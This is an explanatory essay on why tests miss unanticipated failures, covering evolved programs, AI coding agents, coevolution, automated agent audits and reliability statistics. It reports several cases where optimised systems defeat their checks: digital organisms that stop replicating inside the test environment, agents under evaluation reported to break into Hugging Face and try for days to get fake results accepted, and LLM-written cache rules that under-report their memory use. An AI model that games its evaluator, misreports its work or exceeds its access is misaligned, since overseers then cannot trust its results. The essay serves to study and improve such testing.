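Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people make such oversights because they look for options that are normal and that they would like. When asked how a machine might produce smiles, for example, they think of making others happy. This psychological explanation is speculation, but it fits the sorting example, since an engineer imagining faults in a sorting program will probably think of wrongly sorted lists.

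A system may also be unable to take the harmful option until it becomes more capable, as in Yudkowsky's story about heroin. A better oracle would not help in that case, because the harmful behaviour would not yet occur. The system's capability is then another condition that the tests did not vary.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the fast sorting program changes the order of customers with the same date, but a billing program assumes that they stay in their original order. Both programs pass their own tests, yet some customers get the wrong bill.

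In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with AI agents that write GPU kernels. Their tasks range from single operations to groups of operations, complete neural network layers and whole AI models. Kernels at the higher levels use kernels from the levels below.

The researchers first tested each agent's kernels separately, with standard kernels at the lower levels. Five agents produced 71 layer kernels that gave correct results and were at least as fast as the standard ones. When they also switched on each agent's own lower-level kernels, 26 of the 71 failed the correctness check. Half of these failures came from Codex, where 13 of 18 kernels failed. Among the other four agents, 13 of 53 failed, or about a quarter.

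The agents then wrote new kernels for the higher levels on top of their own finished lower-level kernels. This produced 80 correct layer kernels at least as fast as the standard ones, compared with the 45 that had survived the combination before. So the agents could handle the combination once the tests included it.

More failures appeared when kernels ran in whole AI models. Oliaro and colleagues installed two sets of kernels from each agent in 11 models, and only 22 of the 110 installations ran correctly without changes. They then removed the kernels responsible. Of the removals with an identified cause, 86% were due to conflicts with the compiler or to crashes on input sizes that the kernel tests had never produced. The crashes came from untried inputs, so one failure can belong to more than one case. Other sets of kernels passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output.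 With one set, an image generator produced pictures containing only texture.

Separate tests were misleading even about which agent was better. Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level in isolation, but KDA's overall score on whole models was about three times Claude Code's.

Testing every combination of parts is usually impossible. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs, and if each part comes in an old and a new version, there are more than a million possible systems. But a company normally releases only one of them, which it can test as a whole. The problem returns when somebody updates a part, or when the finished system has to work with systems the company does not control.

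### Interference with the test

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment, so they passed the test, returned to the population and replicated quickly there.

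Ofria responded by randomising the inputs in the test environment to make it harder to distinguish from the normal one. The organisms that evolved next randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. Some of them passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards.

These two ways of passing need different remedies. Suppose a mutant has a 20% chance of being detected in any one test. It has an 80% chance of passing one test but only an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests, so repeating the test helps. A mutant that stops replicating whenever it is in the test environment would pass any number of tests. Randomising the inputs was therefore real progress, because it made the problem solvable with more tests.

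Ofria's system measured how quickly mutants replicated and deleted the fast ones, so the only fast mutants to survive were those that replicated slowly during the test. This required no intention to deceive, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately did something similar with software that reduced a diesel car's emissions during official tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had spent days trying to get the scorer to accept fake results.

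### How car makers deal with unknown hazards

Car makers have had to develop a working procedure for unanticipated failures. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The *triggering condition* is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. The cause may be a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, or a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign.

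*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For known hazardous scenarios, the manufacturer has to assess the risk and change the vehicle until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, it has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

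*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and mitigating it as moving it to known and safe. This is the test-and-fix loop, with the important difference that a team of engineers usually makes the repair.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If the harm is the same, a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in a billion hours of driving together carry a thousandth of the risk of one that occurs every thousand hours. A manufacturer also can't measure the unknown area directly, and counting the hazards it has found doesn't show how many remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for determining how many hazardous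 scenarios there are and how often they occur.

One suggested way to look for unknown scenarios is to vary a scenario's parameters systematically or at random. A related standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), has an annex on random testing within set constraints to identify unknown critical scenarios. These standards evidently reflect the view that a planned test can expose a hazard its planners had not imagined.

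ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan for monitoring vehicles after release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that cars also need an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen condition suddenly takes them outside the circumstances their makers designed them for. For example, pulling over can be the right response to a condition that nobody listed, as long as the car detects that something is wrong.

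The four areas do not fit interference very well. If a car drove more cautiously on a test track than on the road, its makers would classify some hazardous scenarios as known and safe. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, which car makers handle separately.

### Whether a suite can catch what nobody imagined

On a strong version of premise 4, unanticipated failures lie outside any suite that people design. This is nearly true by definition if a suite is a list of imagined cases, each with a chosen input and the right answer. The exception is that a test for one fault can reveal another. For example, an input written to check that a program sorts negative numbers correctly might crash it for an unrelated reason.

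A test suite can also include checks that don't require anyone to imagine specific cases. Suppose the sorting company feeds its program files of random characters and checks only whether it crashes, a technique called fuzzing. Sooner or later, a file contains a blank and the program crashes, although nobody had thought of blanks. Comparing the program's answers with those of a trusted reference program catches wrong answers in the same way. Oliaro and colleagues used a check of this kind on whole AI models, and it exposed the texture-only pictures without anyone having to list that fault beforehand.

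The strong claim is therefore false as it stands. For a test to expose a failure, it has to produce the triggering situation, its check has to react to the behaviour, and the system has to behave as it would in actual use. Random inputs with a general check can meet these requirements in some of the five cases but not in others:

| Kind of failure | Can random inputs with a general check expose it? |
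|---|---|
| Untried input of a familiar kind | Yes, if the generator produces it often enough |
| Condition that the tests do not vary | No, until someone varies the condition |
| Harm that no oracle scores | No |
| Parts that fail together | Yes, if the tests run the whole system |
| Interference with the test | Not reliably |

Expanded test suites can catch failures on inputs that no one thought to try, because a random generator can produce such inputs, but rare ones remain a practical problem. A random generator may never produce the long chain of points that made some programs in the HardTests study too slow. If a program fails on a single 32-bit number, the generator needs about four billion attempts on average to hit it. Tests can also catch failures that arise only when components are combined, as long as they run the complete system, because each of those failures then occurs on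 some input to that system.

Expanded tests can catch some of the failures caused by conditions that the original tests did not vary. Random tones could not reveal the temperature problem in Thompson's circuit, but his plan to use ten chips from different batches would vary the circuit's surroundings as well. The chips differ in countless physical details, which can affect the score even if nobody lists them. Expanded tests would still miss failures that depend on a condition that is the same in every test the testers can run, as the short exposure would have been in laboratory tests of leaded petrol.

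Harm that the tests do not score is the clearest example of a failure that random inputs miss, because random inputs add no new checks. The engineers could widen the check by recording everything the program does to the computer and flagging anything the reference program does not do. This would catch the readable copies without anyone having to think of them beforehand. But it works only if the harm shows up in the recordings and a trusted reference program exists. A check for crashes is easy to write because a crash is wrong in almost any program, but there is no comparable check for whether a program harms somebody.

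A system can also interfere with a test by recognising it or altering the score, and it may then pass however good the inputs and the check are. Random inputs can make a test harder to recognise, as they did for Ofria, but detecting any remaining interference requires evidence from outside the test, such as how the organisms behave in the main population.

The word "any" in the strong claim is also ambiguous. Even if every suite misses some failure, which is plausible, it does not follow that there is a single failure that every suite misses. Once somebody can describe a failure, they can usually write a test for it. A suite that checks only sorted lists would miss the readable file, but one that checks permissions would catch it. So premise 4 supports the conclusion that no suite is complete, but not that some failures are impossible to test for.

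### Unanticipated by whom

A failure that one person did not anticipate may be fairly obvious to another. Schmidhuber did not foresee that his goal would reward a machine for encrypting strings of digits, but Yudkowsky pointed it out in the questions after the talk. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. A reader who thinks Ofria should have foreseen his organisms' trick has the advantage of already knowing what happened.

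Under the car makers' standard, whether a failure counts as unanticipated depends on what the development team knows. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, describes unknown hazardous scenarios as those the development organisation still has to find. A competitor may already know about them, so sharing accident data and test scenarios can reduce the number of unanticipated failures without anybody discovering anything new. The date matters too, since ISO describes insufficiencies as known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle".

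A team's knowledge doesn't determine what its tests can find. If one engineer knows that customers' lists contain blanks but never tells the people who write the tests, the suite is no better than if nobody knew. Thompson expected his circuit to have trouble on a second chip, but his search used only one, so the tests could not select against that fault. A test could include the texture-only pictures whether or not anyone expected them.

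Premise 4 therefore depends mostly on whether the testing method can produce the situation and recognise the harm. Foreseeing the particular failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for catching it. People still have to choose the method, and they can overlook something when they do. A random generator varies only what its makers set it to vary, and a check can flag file changes only if somebody thought to record them. This takes less foresight than predicting each failure, because one such decision can expose many faults that nobody has imagined.

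## Letting a program search for the failures

The sorting company could have a program search every candidate for failures before scoring it, instead of adding tests between rounds. This moves the finder from the test-and-fix loop into the optimiser's own loop. The optimiser then no longer has a fixed set of inputs to fit, because the program searches each new candidate for that candidate's weak points.

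Candidates survive when the search program finds no failures in them. Some may still be faulty, and how many depends on how the program picks its inputs and which failures it can recognise.

### Where the inputs and the oracle come from

*Fuzzing* needs the simplest oracle, since it usually checks only whether random inputs make a program crash or hang. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input runs, keep any input that reaches new code, and alter it further. Suppose a program crashes when four bytes of its input match a certain value. Random guessing takes about four billion attempts on average. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so a fuzzer that keeps those inputs and changes one random byte per attempt needs only about 4,000. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partial match doesn't reach new code, so the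 fuzzer again needs about four billion attempts.

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a sorting function that returns an unsorted list, but *property-based testing* can catch it. The tester specifies the allowed inputs and a property that every correct output should have, and a tool generates inputs to find one whose output violates that property. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) lists common kinds of property. For example, sorting a list should keep the same numbers, and decoding an encoded file should give back the original. A *metamorphic* property, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x), relates two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either.

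Hypothesis' *Testing Optimizers*, an article about a Python tool for property-based testing, applies this to a program that packs a knapsack with the most valuable items it can hold. Making another copy of a packed item available should not lower the total value, and a tester can check this without knowing the best packing. The tool found a case where the value fell. The program packed the items with the most value per unit of weight first. With a capacity of 7, two items of value 1 and weight 1, and one item of value 2 and weight 5, it packed all three for a total value of 4. Given a third small item, it packed the three small ones, which left no room for the large one and gave a total value of 3.

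Checking a property is less strict than checking for the right answer, and an optimiser can exploit the difference. A program that packs only the most valuable item that fits might leave most of the knapsack empty, but it would pass this test. It would also pass the article's other test, which removes a packed item and checks that the total does not rise.

Somebody also has to think of the properties. Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent infer them from the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports. After an automatic filter removed the weakest fifth, the researchers reviewed 50 of the remaining reports at random and judged that 56% described real bugs. In one of these, a random-number function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none. Some false alarms arose because the agent could not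 tell what the programmers had intended. For example, it reported that a calendar library put Easter on days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was deliberate because the dates belonged to a different calendar system.

*Differential testing* uses a second program as the oracle, as the sorting company can do with its slow, trusted one. It misses any fault that both programs share. Anyone who starts an automatic search from a human-written program can also use that program for comparison, and Zhou and colleagues built their tool AIChilles for this case.

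### The 49 weaknesses that AIChilles found

The researchers took human-written programs for five tasks:

- *TXN-Sched* puts database transactions in an order that avoids conflicts.
- *EPLB* spreads the work of a language model over many GPUs.
- *Cloudcast* finds cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers.
- *LLM-SQL* rearranges database tables so that a language model can reuse earlier calculations.
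- *Prism* decides which GPU should run which language model.

They tested three frameworks for evolving programs (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), each with GPT-5 and with Claude Opus 4.6. Taking the highest-scoring program from each combination gave them 30 evolved programs.

Let P be the human-written program and P′ the evolved one. On a workload w, P produces a solution of quality q in time t with peak memory m, and P′ produces q′, t′ and m′. P′ has a weakness if there is a valid workload on which at least one of these holds:

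- *Correctness:* P′ crashes or returns an invalid result, and P does not.
- *Time:* t′ > F_t × t, where the user chooses the factor F_t.
- *Memory:* m′ > F_m × m, with another factor that the user chooses.
- *Quality:* q′ < q.

AIChilles first works out which workloads are valid. An ordinary program extracts the parameters from the scoring code, and a language model infers their ranges and any constraints between them. For instance, no model in a Prism workload may be larger than a GPU's memory. Four AI agents, one for each kind of weakness, then alter workloads to widen the gap between P and P′. The tool counts how often each line of P′ runs and favours workloads that produce an unfamiliar pattern of counts, because two workloads that look different may run the same faulty code. It then groups the failures by the function that dominated the run and counts each group as one weakness.

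It found 49 weaknesses, of which 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 solution quality. Many evolved programs had become much more complicated. The human-written Prism program has 45 lines and places each language model in a single pass. Engram's version with Opus has 456 lines, tries many orders and placement rules, and then looks for useful swaps. It scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grows much faster with the number of GPUs. After Zhou and colleagues told them about the weaknesses, the makers of AdaEvolve and Engram acknowledged that a stronger search may more aggressively exploit an evaluator that rewards only the benchmark score. This is close to premise 2.

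One of the crashes occurred in EPLB. The language models it serves contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a popular expert can overload its GPU, so EPLB makes extra copies, or replicas, of the busiest experts. The human-written version adds one replica at a time, giving it to the expert with the most work per replica and then recalculating. AdaEvolve, using Opus, produced a version that adds replicas in batches of 20. For each batch, it lists the busiest experts once and works down the list.

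With 8 experts and 288 replicas, this list has only 8 entries, but the program tries to read 20 and crashes at the ninth. The human-written program handles the same workload. The crash happens only when there are fewer experts than the batch size, and presumably no workload in the evaluator had so few.

The batches can also make the result worse without causing a crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 10 and 10, with one replica each, and the program has two more replicas to hand out. If it adds them one at a time, both go to the busiest expert, whose load per replica falls to 45 and then to 30. If it follows a list made at the start, one goes to the busiest expert and one to another, which leaves the busiest at 45.

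Zhou and colleagues also gave four simpler methods the same six hours and the parameters that AIChilles had worked out. The methods were a random fuzzer, which draws each workload independently; a fuzzer that mutates promising workloads; a property-based tester that looks for any case where P beats P′; and a plain AI agent with all its instructions in a single prompt.

AIChilles found up to 12 running-time weaknesses in a single application, TXN-Sched, while none of the simpler methods found more than three in any application. The simpler methods found no losses of solution quality, which often depended on a particular combination of parameters. They came closest to AIChilles on crashes, but after finding one they often kept producing variations of it. On Prism, the plain agent spent more than AIChilles on language-model output ($10.24 compared with $8.95) but used half the processor time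 (1.2 hours compared with 2.4).

The comparison somewhat favours AIChilles, because it counts distinct weaknesses using the same record of executed lines that guides AIChilles' search. But random fuzzing had the same parameters and six hours, so the comparison still suggests that guidance matters a great deal for finding unusual inputs.

A weakness is not always a defect. A scheduler that takes longer may still be worth using if it finds a better schedule, and with two heuristics for a hard problem, each will often outperform the other on some inputs. The 49 weaknesses also don't show how often the workloads that exposed them would occur in practice.

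### Running the search inside the optimisation loop

Zhou and colleagues then used AdaEvolve with Opus 4.6 to try to prevent the weaknesses. In one version, they only warned the model in its prompt about the four kinds of weakness. In another, AIChilles ran 100 iterations of its search against every candidate. If it found a weakness, the candidate received a penalty of −100, and the model was shown the workload and the kind of weakness before it wrote the next candidate.

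The table compares the benchmark scores with those of the human-written programs.

| Task | Original search | Warning in the prompt | AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TXN-Sched | +49.8% | +16.9% | +3.9% |
| Prism | +19.9% | +10.6% | 0% |
| EPLB | +11.9% | +8.7% | +21.4% |
| LLM-SQL | +5.5% | +6.1% | +2.9% |
| Cloudcast | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

Despite the warning, all five programs had at least one weakness, and each of the four kinds appeared in at least one program. With AIChilles in the loop, the tool found no weaknesses in any of the final programs, but the gain on Prism disappeared and the gain on TXN-Sched fell from almost 50% to 3.9%.

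Some of the lost gain may have been real, coming from programs that a company would happily use. The penalty applies to any candidate that is clearly worse than the human-written program on even one workload that AIChilles can find. A scheduler that does much better on ordinary workloads and slightly worse on a rare one gets the same penalty as a scheduler that crashes. On Prism, the final score equals that of the human-written program, so the search probably found no improvement that avoided the penalty.

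The score rose on EPLB. The penalties may have steered the search away from batching and towards a better method, much as stronger tests seemed to help when He and colleagues trained a model on HardTests. The rise may also have been luck, since there is only one score for each task and method.

### What a clean result from the same tool shows

The researchers checked the final programs with AIChilles, the same tool that the search had been optimised against. A candidate could avoid the penalty by being sound or by having only faults that AIChilles does not find. Even a tool that rarely misses a faulty candidate will probably miss one if the search proposes enough of them.

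If AIChilles missed a faulty candidate by chance, a fresh run would probably catch it, but not if the failure needed a parameter value outside the range the language model had inferred. The clean result is good evidence that the final programs lack the faults AIChilles normally finds, but weak evidence about other faults. A *held-out finder*, such as a different tool or a person whose results never reach the search, would be a better check. Zhou and colleagues could have reserved one of their simpler methods for this, although those methods found few of the weaknesses even in the original programs.

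People also chose the four kinds of weakness, and none covers a scheduler that always puts one customer's transactions last, or a sorting program that leaves behind readable copies of customers' lists. This search mainly helps with untried inputs, one of the five kinds of unanticipated failure. It can also vary conditions such as the number of GPUs, if they are among its parameters.

*Vulcan* (2025) describes a fault that better workloads alone would not have exposed. The researchers used a language model to evolve rules for a cache, a small, fast store that must discard old items to make room for new ones. Each rule had to report how much memory its own records used. When the researchers read the fifty rules the model had written, they found that all of them under-reported this figure. The best rules appeared to improve on a simple one by 3 to 5.1%, but part of that gain came from exceeding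 the memory limit.

The evaluator relied on the rules' own reports, so no workload would have exposed the fault. AIChilles measures peak memory itself, so it might have caught the fault, but only because its designers had decided to measure memory.

### Tests that evolve along with the programs

The idea of letting tests adapt to the candidates is much older than AI agents. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for *sorting networks* that sort 16 items with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, like the one in the company's program for ten numbers. The best network people had designed needed 60 comparisons.

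Simulated evolution with random test lists found a sorting network with 65 comparisons. After the first few generations, almost every network sorted most of the lists correctly, so the tests barely distinguished good networks from better ones. Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network in the same place failed to sort. When a faulty kind of network became common, tests that exposed its fault spread too. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons.

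The parasites made the search more effective, but they did not prove that the result was correct. Sorting networks can be tested completely, because a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any other sequence of the same length. A network for 16 items therefore needs only 2^16 = 65,536 tests. The company could check a network for ten numbers with 1,024 tests, but those tests would not show what happens to an eleventh number. Most programs have no such complete test, so the only evidence that they are correct is that the evolving tests found no more failures.

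Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes several ways in which this kind of *coevolution* goes wrong. In one, called *cycling*, later candidates can lose an ability that the tests no longer check, because they have to beat only the current tests. In the sorting example, tests with repeated numbers might spread because the current programs drop repeats. The next programs handle repeats but fail on long lists, so long lists spread, and programs that drop repeats come back. Scores can go up and down without lasting progress. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, showed that cycling occurs even in very simple number games.

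One remedy, which Rosin introduced in 1997, is a "hall of fame". It keeps the best individual from every generation, and later opponents compete against a sample of them. This is much the same as an expanding test suite. Cartlidge points out that, as the hall grows, the current opponents make up a shrinking share of the tests. Eventually the process is close to ordinary evolution against a fixed score and loses the advantage of adapting the tests.

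Another problem is *disengagement*, in which one population, the tests or the programs, gets too far ahead of the other. If every program fails every test, or every program passes every test, the programs all get the same score and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Both populations then drift, and they can lose useful abilities.

AIChilles partly protects against both problems. It stores workloads that exposed weaknesses and replays them against later programs for the same task, which helps prevent cycling. It also counts a workload only if the human-written program does better on it than the program being tested, which rules out workloads too hard for any program.

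Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, build such a memory into their method. A language model writes solvers, which are programs for packing and routing problems, and generators, which produce difficult problems for the solvers. For each solver s and generator g, the method calculates U(s, g), the average gap between the solver's results and a reference value. The model writes solvers to make U small and generators to make it large.

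All earlier solvers and generators stay in the pool. In each round, the method finds the mixture of generators that is hardest for the best mixture of solvers. The language model then writes a new solver for that mixture of generators and a new generator against that mixture of solvers. Ke and colleagues report that this consistently did better than the same kind of program search with a fixed source of problems, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

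*RAISE* (2026), which also evolves programs against increasingly difficult problems, found that scoring candidates by their worst result to guard against rare failures can make selection unstable, because a single odd case may determine which candidates survive. It uses the average over the difficult cases instead, so a candidate can fail badly on one of them and still survive if it does well enough on the rest. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) keeps a new program if it improves the worst case or is sufficiently different from the others.

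### Automated audits of language models

An AI agent that answers customers or operates a computer has no trusted reference program, and people can give it almost any instruction. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) notes that automated methods can look for specific unwanted behaviours, while people have discovered many surprising ones through open-ended conversation, which is expensive and hard to do on a large scale. Its method trains language models to find prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model, with success rates above 80%, but somebody still has to choose the behaviour.

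*ProbeAgent* (2026) searches for failures without needing a list of them in advance. It ran AI agents in 347 automatically generated environments where the outcome could be checked, collected 1,244 failures with explanations, and used these to generate 536 descriptions of ways to fail. In one, an agent transferred a case to a person and treated the job as finished, skipping the required closing steps. In others, an agent planned an action without taking it, or continued its research without ever delivering the file.

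The researchers also sorted the failures into eight fixed categories for comparison. The instruction violations category contained 107 of the new groups, and the verification failures category contained 102. The new descriptions may be more useful for repairs, since an omitted closing step and an undelivered file probably need different fixes.

The designers did not have to specify these failures beforehand, which is further evidence against the strong version of premise 4. But a check for task completion alone would still pass an agent that completed the task and also sent the customer's details to a stranger.

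*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines failure more broadly, as an unsafe action that the user did not intend. It searches for such actions by making subtle changes to harmless instructions, then groups the successful cases into categories. This definition can cover harms that nobody listed, but a person or a model has to judge whether each action fits it. If developers then train an agent to avoid whatever the judge flags, the training may favour harms that the judge overlooks, as Wentworth argues happens with human raters.

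## Estimating the failures that no test has shown

No search for failures, however good, shows how many it has missed. One reply is that engineers don't need to identify the remaining failures if they can show that all of them together are rare. The earlier calculation with 3,000 random tests gives such evidence for a program chosen before the tests. How useful this evidence is depends on how low the failure rate has to be and on what happens to the system after the tests.

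### How long a clean record has to be

The most often quoted requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement doesn't cover software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think software should also have to meet numerical targets and be shown to meet them.

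Testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates in any reasonable time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

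A long period without failures also shows less than one might hope. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failures come at a constant but unknown rate, and the testers have no prior opinion about that rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 9% chance of running another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before the program had an even chance of running another billion.

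Testers who already have good reason to trust the program can conclude more, but very little of their confidence then comes from the test. One such reason is the record of the method used to build the program. If all ten earlier projects using it met their target, and the testers know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high for an airliner.

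Another approach is to have separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two of them fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly. Programs from several runs of the same search might share even more faults, because a gap in the test suite could let the same fault through each time.

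All this applies to extremely low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing even at its strictest level, although the standard notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The time required also depends on how quickly the tests run. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that handles one input a month in use but ten a second in testing. Few control systems are like this, but the sorting company has a similar advantage. A computer can sort three million short random lists very quickly, and sorting them all correctly would show a failure rate below 1 in a million.

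### Extrapolating from the faults already fixed

Engineers who have been finding and fixing faults have more evidence than passed tests alone provide. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the program's past failures and extends it to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. Over six stages of debugging, one program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, and if the line continues, the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

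Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing at much lower levels of reliability. During tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 computers ran the same program, such a fault would cause an error about once a year.

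Most growth models also assume that repairs work. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program less reliable by any amount. To rule out such a loss of reliability by testing, engineers would have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which brings back the problem of the clean record.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

How much safer a system gets when failures are fixed one at a time depends on how many kinds of failure make up the total. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains this with self-driving cars. If critical accidents should happen no more than once in 100 million miles, he recommends testing for three to ten times that distance, or up to a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

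In both of Koopman's examples, a car meets a dangerous "surprise" once every million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. During a billion miles of testing, each kind appears about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing again produces about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is of a different kind, and 99% of the kinds never appear.

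| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Miles per surprise after all repairs | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds, nearly a thousand successful repairs make the car only about 1% safer. This supports premise 3 even when no optimiser is choosing faulty candidates. Koopman does not claim to know that real driving has so many rare kinds of surprise. He calls the distribution "heavy tail", meaning that rare events together make up a large share of the total, but he adds a question mark. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a short blog post, concludes that cars will also need to detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation so that they can stay safe in it.

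A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, describes an insurer that finds a way to prevent each kind of fire after it happens. After some decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but the rare catastrophes that could ruin it are still to come. It has also eliminated the smaller fires that might have warned of them. A system that rarely fails can therefore still have a high expected loss, if the failures that remain are the worst ones.

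The post also argues that if a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact, there are a trillion places where problems can arise. (Counting each set of six once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one by one.) One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. Each of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of failure is indeed extremely unlikely, but together they still cause a surprise every million miles. Another commenter argued that a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which testing can reach in some fields. The post's author agreed that big technology companies do very well with software full of bugs, but said this is because their software doesn't need to be highly reliable.

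### Counting the failures that appeared only once

Testers who don't know whether they face 100 kinds of failure or 100,000 can learn a lot from how often the same kind comes back. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number. If f₁ types of failure appear exactly once in n random tests, the probability that the next test shows a type not seen before is about

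f₁ / n

If 12 types appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, this is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, or roughly 1 in 830.

This works because the tests came in random order, so each of the 10,000 was equally likely to be last. The last test would have shown a new type of failure only if no other test showed that type, which is true of just 12 tests. The chance that it showed a new type was therefore 12 in 10,000, and the chance for the next test is almost the same. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many unseen types there are or what they look like.

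In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles. The estimate is therefore 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the rate that remains after all the repairs. With 100 kinds, the estimate is almost certainly zero. Testers can therefore tell the two situations apart without seeing the surprises they have missed.

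The estimate is rough when the count is small, since a count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. The testers also have to keep recording failures of types they have already seen. If they repair each fault as soon as it appears, every type appears only once, and they can no longer use the count to tell a few common faults from many rare ones.

Böhme (2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing in *STADS*. He compares a fuzzer's inputs to the animals that ecologists collect in a rainforest. The ecologists use the number of species seen only once to help estimate how much they have missed. If a fuzzer has found no failures, counting failures gives an estimate of zero, which may be too optimistic. Testers can instead count something more common, such as the paths that inputs take through the program.

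Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 50 paths have each been taken by exactly one input. The probability that the next input takes a new path is then about 50 in a million. A first failure would also be something new, so its probability should be no higher than the probability of seeing anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound on the probability of a first failure.

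If the million inputs were independent, the simpler calculation for a run with no failures would give a tighter bound, about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The count of paths is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to explore and whether another week of fuzzing is worthwhile.

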